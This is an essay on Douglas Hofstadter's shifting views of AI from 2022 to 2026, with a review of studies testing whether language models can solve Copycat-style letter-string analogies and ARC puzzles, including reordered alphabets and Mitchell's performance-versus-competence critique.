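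The forecast about translation soon proved wrong. By 2022 Hofstadter was writing that neural networks "translate complex, highly idiomatic passages in a split second". Bigger datasets were a large part of the change, along with better network designs and more computing power.

### GPT-3 and the summer of 2023

That sentence comes from an essay in *The Economist*. *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter* (2022) begins by listing achievements he had never expected to see in his lifetime. Hofstadter then turns to GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that he and his colleague David Bender had been asking absurd questions. When they asked what fried eggs eat for breakfast, GPT-3 answered toast and fruit. When they asked when Egypt was transported for the second time across the Golden Gate Bridge, it answered October 13, 2017. Hofstadter called the answers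 "cluelessly clueless" because the system had no idea that it had no idea, and concluded that there were no concepts behind them.

The examples show that GPT-3 did not object to nonsense. They are weaker evidence that it had no concepts at all, because a system trained to continue text plausibly may give a silly answer to a silly question even if it could have identified the question as silly. Hofstadter conceded that networks combining language with sight, hearing and physical action might eventually form flexible concepts. He thought machine consciousness was at least decades away, but asked readers not to hold him to it, as his record of prediction was not impressive.

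In June 2023 Indiana University encouraged its staff to try drafting syllabuses and emails with chatbots. Hofstadter replied on 22 June in *The Atlantic* with *Generative AI Should Not Replace Thinking at My University*. He wrote that, as far as he could tell, these systems had understood nothing "in the way that an intelligent human being would".

He sounded very different on the podcast, which came out a week later. He called it a mistake to say that everything from systems like ChatGPT is meaningless. To explain why, he described a program he had written in the 1960s that strung words together at random into grammatical sentences. Its words meant nothing because they didn't correspond to anything in the world. He argued that words acquire meaning when they correspond to things in the world consistently and over a long time. He said ChatGPT's words now did so to a great extent, although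 he had recently seen it "prove" that every number of the form 3*n* + 1 is odd (if *n* is 1, the number is 4). He went on to say that meaning implies ideas, ideas imply thinking, and thinking implies some degree of consciousness. He called this a slippery slope and said that nobody knew how far down it we were.

The steps do not follow automatically, since few people would infer that a pocket calculator has ideas, even though its digits correspond very reliably to numbers. But Hofstadter was applying an account of meaning he had already worked out in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* to a new case, and the result alarmed him.

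On this podcast, he said "everything that I used to believe was the case is being overturned". He was talking about how fast machines were taking over from people, which he said might have been acceptable over hundreds of years but was happening within a few years. He no longer expected machines to stay below the human level. Part of him thought they would eclipse humanity in five years, and part of him thought it would take twenty. He had also begun to suspect that the human mind was less complex than he had believed.

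In July he published another hostile essay in *The Atlantic*. A reader had sent him a first-person account of why he wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, generated by GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Mill (2023), in *Hofstadter on LLMs*, quotes him calling such models "repellent and threatening to humanity" and saying that the generated text had "zero authenticity". He also feared that people would accept systems with no experience outside text as reliable authorities on the world. According to The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the "nature of truth"* (2023), he thought this could undermine truth itself.

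A few days later David Brooks, a columnist at *The New York Times*, reported a phone call with Hofstadter. Hofstadter told him that intelligence means finding the essence of a situation, which people mostly do by analogy. For example, if a columnist hears that you skipped his column and replies that he never wanted you to read it anyway, you think "sour grapes" because you recognise his behaviour as belonging to a familiar category. Hofstadter said that AI could not do this reliably two years earlier but now did it all the time, and he asked how anyone could then say that it did not understand.

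This statement bears more directly on *Fluid Concepts and Creative Analogies* than any other he made in 2023. He still believed that thinking is analogy-making, and now believed machines had begun to do it. However, Brooks paraphrased most of this and mentioned no tests to support it.

Hofstadter's essays and interviews are partly compatible. A text that impersonates someone is inauthentic whether or not its producer can think, and a university might be wrong to let a machine do its writing even if the machine thinks very well. But in the July essay Hofstadter described a chatbot as "chatting randomly away", which is hard to reconcile with the view that its words correspond systematically to the world. He seems either to have held both views that summer or to have believed one and hoped the other was true.

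### How can a one-way network think?

One surprise Hofstadter described to Kim concerned the feed-forward networks in language models, which pass signals through their layers in one direction, from the input text to a prediction of the next word. He said he would never have thought that deep thinking could come out of such a network. His own theories had relied on loops. In Copycat, every small step alters the workspace or the slipnet, which affects the steps that follow. *I Am a Strange Loop*, his 2007 book, explains the self as a loop in which a system represents itself.

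The usual reply is that he described the network correctly but left out how it generates text. A language model produces one word, or part of a word, at a time. The software adds it to the text so far and runs the network again on the result. To multiply 17 by 24, for example, a model can write that 17 times 20 is 340, then that 17 times 4 is 68, and then add the two results, which are now part of its input. Each pass through the network has a fixed number of steps, but a longer answer takes more passes. The process as a whole therefore contains a loop, and the growing text works rather like Copycat's workspace.

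The loop is fairly narrow. Later passes can reuse some intermediate results from earlier ones, but the output of the last layers can get back to the first layers only as text. This is more like someone thinking on paper than like the dense feedback between neurons in a brain.

A loop in the processing is also different from a system that represents itself. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *LLMs and self-referentiality*, says that feeding text back into a model is "just dynamical feedback", not self-reference. He argues that language models learned to talk about themselves as a by-product of learning to talk about everything else, so nobody had to build self-reference into them. He concedes that a strange loop might emerge in a trained model, since Hofstadter never said that engineers would have to build one, but he doubts that anyone who had not grown up on *Gödel, Escher,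 Bach* would find the idea useful. This is a good argument against a belief that many readers took from that book, but the thesis about analogy does not depend on that belief.

### Had he changed his mind?

Commentators summed up the podcast by saying that Hofstadter had changed his mind. He had certainly changed it about timing, and both on the podcast and to Brooks he went further than before in granting that machines think. But he had always held that machines could think in principle, and he had been frightened for years. If he remembers the essay title correctly, his timescale changed most, from 500 years to about 100, long before language models.

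He also did not retract the 1995 book. On the podcast he discussed *Gödel, Escher, Bach* and *I Am a Strange Loop* but did not name *Fluid Concepts and Creative Analogies*. He did not say whether its criticisms of other programs had been fair, or whether researchers should have built more programs like Copycat. But his surprise at feed-forward networks counts indirectly against his expectations about how to build AI, because he had believed that a thinking machine would need an architecture about as complex as the brain's.

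In June 2025 Hofstadter told Horgan that he was still frightened, more by AI as a whole than by ChatGPT. He compared humanity to a driver who enters thick fog and presses harder on the accelerator. The Singularity now seemed "very possible" to him. He could not give a time frame, but he wondered whether to change the title of his old essay again, to "Who will be we, in 2033?"

A letter Hofstadter wrote the same year can look like a reversal. In *Are LLMs starting to become sentient?*, Marcus published Hofstadter's reply to a reader who believed that language models had become conscious. Hofstadter had received dozens of similar emails, full of chatbot-written passages about recursion and "equations" in which trust multiplied by recognition gives alignment. He found nothing in these passages that resembled "genuine reflection, genuine thinking", and he warned the reader about the Eliza effect.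 He wrote that being an "I" involves experiences in the physical world, with suffering, joy, humour and fear of death.

The letter is about claims of machine consciousness and the texts people sent Hofstadter to support them. In 2025 he apparently found those texts empty but still expected machines to overtake humanity soon, and these views are compatible. The letter is harder to reconcile with the podcast, where he had inferred thinking from meaningful words, and some consciousness from thinking. In the letter he treats fluent words as weak evidence of either, because the models have been trained on thousands of stories about conscious robots.

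### Machine discovery in 1995 and 2026

In the preface with the remark about jokes, Hofstadter also complained that respected magazines and journals gave "complete credence" to claims that programs were modelling scientific discovery. He was still scornful about machine mathematics in his June 2023 essay. Friends had sent him two ChatGPT attempts to prove Fermat's last theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. Both contained "pathetic errors at a middle-school level".

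In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem. Dozens of AI agents wrote it in eleven days under one researcher, according to the company's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026). Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem in the 1990s, so the agents' achievement was in mathematical writing, not discovery. The following month, OpenAI's models did make a discovery when they proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof, with a computer-checkable version, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026). Hofstadter does not appear to have commented publicly on either result.

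The criticism of BACON, the program that "rediscovered" Kepler's law, still holds despite these proofs, because it concerned how much of the work BACON's designers had done for it. It does not apply to the new systems, because nobody could have arranged the inputs to suit a proof that nobody had, although people did choose the problem and state it precisely. The Eliza effect cannot explain the result away either. A proof checker's verdict does not depend on what words suggest to a human reader, so a valid proof would still pass if someone replaced all its names with arbitrary labels.

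In 1995, Hofstadter thought that computers would need a much better science of the mind before they could manage even a joke. The proofs do count against that view, because engineers built these systems without such a science.

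## Can language models solve the book's kind of problem?

Researchers have also given language models the book's own kind of puzzle, such as deciding what *ijk* changes to, which is very different from proving a theorem. In the resulting dispute, Keith Holyoak, who helped build Copycat's rival ACME, has argued that language models can make analogies between letter strings. Melanie Mitchell, who built Copycat with Hofstadter, has been one of the main sceptics.

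### GPT-3 against 57 students

For *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022) wrote new letter-string problems and gave them to GPT-3 and 57 undergraduates. Each problem used one of six changes, such as adding the next letter, replacing the last letter with its successor, removing a repeated letter, or sorting a scrambled string. In the easiest problems the two strings were alike, as in the *ijk* puzzle. Harder problems added up to three complications, which Webb and colleagues call generalizations. For example, the target string might have doubled letters (*iijjkkll*), run backwards (*lkji*), or have an *x* after every letter.

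GPT-3 did better than the students overall. Its odds of a correct answer were 1.76 times theirs, so on a problem where a student had a 50% chance, GPT-3 would have had about a 64% chance. Most of this advantage came from the easiest problems. Both did worse on problems with more complications, and the kinds of problem that were hard for students tended to be hard for GPT-3 (correlation 0.7). GPT-3 also did well when the target was a series of words. For example, if *abc* changes to *abd*, then "cold, cool, warm" should change to "cold, cool, hot". Copycat's designers had meant "successor" to represent relations like this one, but their program could handle only letters.

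Webb and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 could reason by analogy without being trained to. But when de Varda, Saponaro and Marelli (2025) repeated the experiment with Mixtral-8x7B, a model anyone can download, that model did not beat people on letter strings.

### Reordered alphabets

Letter-string puzzles have been in print since the 1980s and appear on many web pages, so GPT-3 might have learned the answers, or at least the pattern, from its training text. Webb and colleagues admitted this possibility during peer review. Hodel and West (2024), in *Response*, add that memory could explain why GPT-3's error patterns resemble people's, because people find the complicated problems hard and publish fewer solutions to them.

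Critics tested this by changing the alphabet. Suppose *e* and *m* swap places, so that the alphabet begins *a b c d m f g h i j k l e n*. If *abcd* changes to *abcm*, what does *ijkl* change to? The letter after *d* is now *m*, so the rule is still "replace the last letter by its successor". The letter after *l* is now *e*, so the answer is *ijke*. This problem is unlikely to be in anyone's training data, and a solver who relies on the usual alphabet will say *ijkm*. But the swap also adds work, because the solver has to look letters up in an unfamiliar list and ignore a very familiar one.

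Hodel and West shuffled the whole alphabet and made some changes span two letters instead of one. They gave 121 students 18 problems each. With both modifications, GPT-3 got less than 10% right on four of the six types of change, while the students did about as well as on the original problems. GPT-3 could still remove a repeated letter or sort a string, which only require deleting or rearranging letters already there. Before the students took the test, Taylor Webb told Hodel and West that he expected people to find the modified problems much harder too.

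Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ran a larger experiment with 263 people recruited online. They made 28 alphabets with between two and twenty letters reordered, and others made of symbols. On problems without complications, people averaged 75% across all the alphabets, compared with 49% for GPT-3, 45% for GPT-4 and 35% for GPT-3.5. People's accuracy hardly changed from one alphabet to another, while the models' fell, especially on symbols. On the hardest problems, which had three complications, people averaged 26% and GPT-4 about 20%, and reordering the alphabet made little difference to either.

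Children cope with new alphabets as well as adults do. In *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2024) gave 62 adults, 42 children aged seven to nine, and four models simple problems in the Latin alphabet, the Greek alphabet, and a made-up list of symbols such as \* @ % !. The table gives the percentage each group got right.

| | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
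|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88 | 91 | 89 |
| Children | 62 | 66 | 67 |
| GPT-4o | 85 | 63 | 48 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79 | 74 | 27 |
| Claude 3.5 | 68 | 62 | 46 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60 | 39 | 14 |

GPT-4o did much better than the children and almost as well as the adults on problems using the Latin alphabet, but much worse than both groups on problems using symbols. A single score on familiar problems would not have shown this difference.

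### Did the new alphabets test analogy or counting?

Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied that their critics had made the problems harder in a way that had little to do with analogy. In a shuffled alphabet, a solver must work out each letter's position in the list, and language models were known to be bad at counting. In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2025), they report that GPT-4 solved only 21.7% of shuffled-alphabet problems, but that a version able to write and run code did about as well as people, without being told to use code for this. When they told it not to run code, its score dropped to 22.5%.

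The code only converted letters into positions. In the alphabet with *e* and *m* swapped, *abcd* becomes 1, 2, 3, 4 and *abcm* becomes 1, 2, 3, 5. The target *ijkl* becomes 9, 10, 11, 12. The model still has to draw the analogy and raise the last number by one, to 13, which is the position of *e*. Asking GPT-4 to write out its reasoning also helped, though less. In a separate test, GPT-4 correctly identified how far apart two letters were in the shuffled alphabet only 10.8% of the time.

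These results are good evidence that trouble with counting held GPT-4 back, but it cannot explain all the errors. Lewis and Mitchell had found that the models they tested could usually name the letter before or after a given one in the altered alphabets. Stevenson and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 did this about equally well with Latin letters, Greek letters and symbols, even though its analogies got worse.

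Lewis and Mitchell also tried a task without an alphabet. They gave people and GPT-4 grids of digits that followed a pattern and had one entry missing. When the gap was in the usual place, at the bottom right, GPT-4 got 81% right and people got 72%. When the gap could be anywhere, GPT-4 fell to 48% and people scored 77%. GPT-4 could locate the gap, and did so correctly in all nine of the grids they used to check.

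Webb and colleagues call the conversion to numbers "rerepresentation", which means redescribing an unfamiliar problem until it resembles a familiar one. Chalmers, French and Hofstadter had argued that earlier programs lacked this ability, so it matters that the model wrote the conversion itself. But the problem came with an ordered list of letters, which was a strong hint to use each letter's position.

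*LLMs as Models for Analogical Reasoning* (Musker, Duchnowski and colleagues, 2024) uses problems in which the useful description is harder to find. In one of them, a horse and a cat each correspond to four asterisks, an ant to six exclamation marks, and a chicken to two exclamation marks. A human then corresponds to two asterisks, because the number of symbols gives the number of legs and the asterisk means "mammal". A solver has to pick out these two facts from everything it knows about animals, and cannot rely on a rule about strings of symbols. Copycat could not attempt this without a great deal of new engineering.

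According to the survey *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025), Claude 3 matched people on problems of this kind, while GPT-4 and Llama 405B fell short. On a related task, Musker and colleagues found that shuffling the examples or adding an irrelevant one lowered the models' performance more than people's. They conclude that language models show one way general learning could produce human-level analogies, but probably not the way people produce them.

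### Reasoning models and ARC

All these models are now obsolete. The leading models of 2025 and 2026 are reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, and many can also run code. The letter-string experiments gave the older models little chance to write out any working. Lewis and Mitchell used simple prompts that asked for an immediate answer, and Stevenson and colleagues limited each reply to ten tokens, or word fragments. It would be surprising if the best current models still failed on a swapped *e* and *m*. However, *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (Donvito and Lieto, 2026) reports that nobody had systematically assessed newer systems such as GPT-5.2 on analogy and metaphor.

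The closest recent evidence comes from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Like letter-string problems, these puzzles are set in a tiny world and require an abstract description of a change, but they give several examples, which narrows down the possible rules.

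AI systems struggled with ARC for years. By 2026 they had nearly solved the original version, and its organisers had released two harder versions. In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) gave 400 of the original puzzles to five models from earlier that year. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 solved between 84% and 89% of them.

Beger and colleagues then asked whether a model that can apply a rule can also use it in other ways. For each puzzle, they asked the models to do five things:

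- write a program that carries out the rule
- judge which of five new pairs of grids follow it
- invent a new pair
- repair a faulty pair
- work backwards from a finished grid to a possible starting grid

The five models passed all five tests on only 21% to 58% of the puzzles. On 50 new puzzles the team wrote, they passed all five on 1% to 8%.

Part of this drop comes from requiring a pass on all five tests, since a solver with an independent 90% chance on each would pass all five only 59% of the time. The models also ran mostly at low reasoning effort, and stronger models have come out since. The team did not measure how often people pass all five tests, so there is no proper human score for comparison. It kept a new puzzle if at least one of two or three colleagues could solve the ordinary version. However, the scores on the original puzzles probably overstate the models' ability, because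 at least some of the models had trained on those puzzles.

The most convincing sign of fragility is how much the results varied. In two runs on the same set of puzzles, GPT-5.4 passed all five tests on 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in the other, but only 146 puzzles passed in both. Beger and colleagues also took 20 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had passed and tested it ten more times on each, with new grids. It failed at least once on 15 of the 20.

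They put more weight on the finding that when a model had written a correct program but made a mistake on another test, the mistake matched its own program only 21% of the time. A correct program will disagree with almost any wrong answer, so the low figure is not very striking. It does rule out the explanation that the model was faithfully following a different rule. People also misapply rules they know, so the useful comparison would be how often people and models each do this.

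### What happens inside the models

Researchers can also look for abstract reasoning in a model's internal workings. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* describes a three-stage process. Suppose the first and third words in a pattern are the same, as in "dog, cat, dog". In the early layers, some components replace the words with abstract labels, in effect A, B, A, according to which words match. Components in the middle layers use the labels to continue the pattern, and later ones turn the resulting label back into a word. A model that works like this can continue the pattern with words it has never seen together.

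*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) applies the same kind of analysis to letter strings in two small models. The technique copies internal activity from a run on a successor problem into a run on a predecessor problem and measures how far this pushes the output toward the successor rule. With two worked examples in the prompt, both models solved most successor problems but did worse on predecessor problems, in which only the first letter changes, as when *bcd* becomes *acd*. On these, Gemma, one of the two models, always got the unchanged last letter right but got the changed letter right only 24% of the time.

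This research counts against the view that language models only retrieve text they have seen. But a label such as A is a placeholder that can hold any word, while a concept in Copycat can slip into a neighbouring concept when the situation requires it. So a model could be excellent at handling placeholders and still never try reading *xyz* backwards.

### What counts as a correct analogy?

Webb, Holyoak and Lu used their own intuition to decide which answer to each letter-string problem was correct, and the later studies kept their scoring. Mitchell objected that the word "accuracy" implies each problem has only one right answer. Hodel and West accepted the objection but used the word anyway, to keep their results comparable. Stevenson and colleagues conceded that *pqrd*, the literal answer for *pqrs*, is also possible, but marked such answers wrong because most people prefer *pqrt*.

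Scoring by preference makes some errors hard to interpret. In the alphabet with *e* and *m* swapped, *abcd* changes to *abcm*, and a solver who answers *ijkm* for *ijkl* may have fallen back on the usual alphabet. But the literal rule "replace the last letter by *m*" also gives *ijkm*, so the solver may instead have followed the instructions and found a dull but valid analogy. Webb and colleagues found that 38% of GPT-4's errors on shuffled alphabets fitted some valid alternative rule, compared with 39% of people's errors.

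Copycat was meant to produce the range of answers that people give, with the strange ones rare, and to have some ability to tell which are better. The letter-string studies of language models could hardly test for this, because they set temperature to zero. In a language model, temperature controls how random the choice of words is, and at zero the model gives nearly the same answer every time.

A better test would run each model hundreds of times on problems on which people disagree, such as *ijkk*, *mrrjjj* and *xyz*, and compare the spread of its answers with people's. Both would then rate answers they had not come up with. For other analogies, *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* (2026) systematically compares the full range of human and model answers on a large open-ended task, which it notes earlier work had not done. PotARCin does not provide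 such a comparison for letter strings, because its puzzles have a designated rule and Beger and colleagues leave conceptual slippage for future work.

A program with high accuracy has still picked up a good deal of human taste, because the answers scored as correct are mostly the ones people like best. But most of the problems used do not require the kind of insight Hofstadter and Mitchell admired in *wyz*. And no program's score could show that analogy is the core of human thinking, since that is a claim about people.

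### Mitchell's view in 2026, and the case against it

Mitchell said in March 2026 that dealing with novelty requires some kind of model of the world, and that analogy is very much part of this. She did not think language models had that capacity yet (Riley, 2026, *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*).

She explained her reasons in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), an interview about how to test AI. Her main distinction is between performance and competence. A student who has memorised a solution performs well without being competent, and a slightly different problem will expose this. She wants AI researchers to borrow methods from psychologists who study babies and animals, such as control experiments, new variations on each test, and close attention to failures. In one control experiment, a system that answered questions about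 scientific diagrams well could still answer them without seeing the diagrams.

Mitchell doubts that "real understanding" is a single thing. She suggests that deep understanding might mean understanding something in many different ways, which is the idea behind PotARCin's five tests. Her example is chatbots that write a beautiful short story and then often fail in odd ways when someone asks them questions about it.

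One objection is that people are brittle too. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) compares people with 46 models on everyday cause and effect, using problems that differ by a single word. Both people and models could work out when soup would get warmer, but did badly when the soup was sitting on a table and the answer was "colder". If failing on a small variation shows that a model lacks competence, it should show the same about people. Mitchell's best reply is that her comparisons usually find a difference between people and models. That is true of the reordered alphabets, but PotARCin lacks the human scores needed for a comparison.

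Her distinction can also work in the models' favour. As she says, someone can be competent and still perform badly because of an unrelated obstacle. Webb and colleagues argued that counting was such an obstacle, and they turned out to be largely right about GPT-4 and shuffled alphabets.

The evidence hardest to reconcile with Mitchell's view comes from mathematics. In the interview, she discussed an AI solution to the unit distance problem, a long-standing puzzle of Paul Erdős's. The solution combined two areas of mathematics in a new way, and she called it creative. She also said she did not know how to talk about transferring knowledge to new areas when a model has been trained on everything. This difficulty is fair, but it risks making the question one-sided, because any success can be credited to training while every failure still counts against the model. The unit distance problem was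 unsolved, so it is one of the few cases where the answer cannot have been in the training data.

Mitchell wondered whether the model had just tried a huge number of combinations. She recalled EURISKO, an early discovery program by Douglas Lenat that generated hundreds of ideas, mostly junk, and relied on a person to pick the good ones. She also asked whether success in pure mathematics might lead to little elsewhere, as Deep Blue's victory at chess did. The chess comparison is the weaker of her two doubts, because Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas language models that do mathematics can also write programs, translate and solve ARC puzzles.
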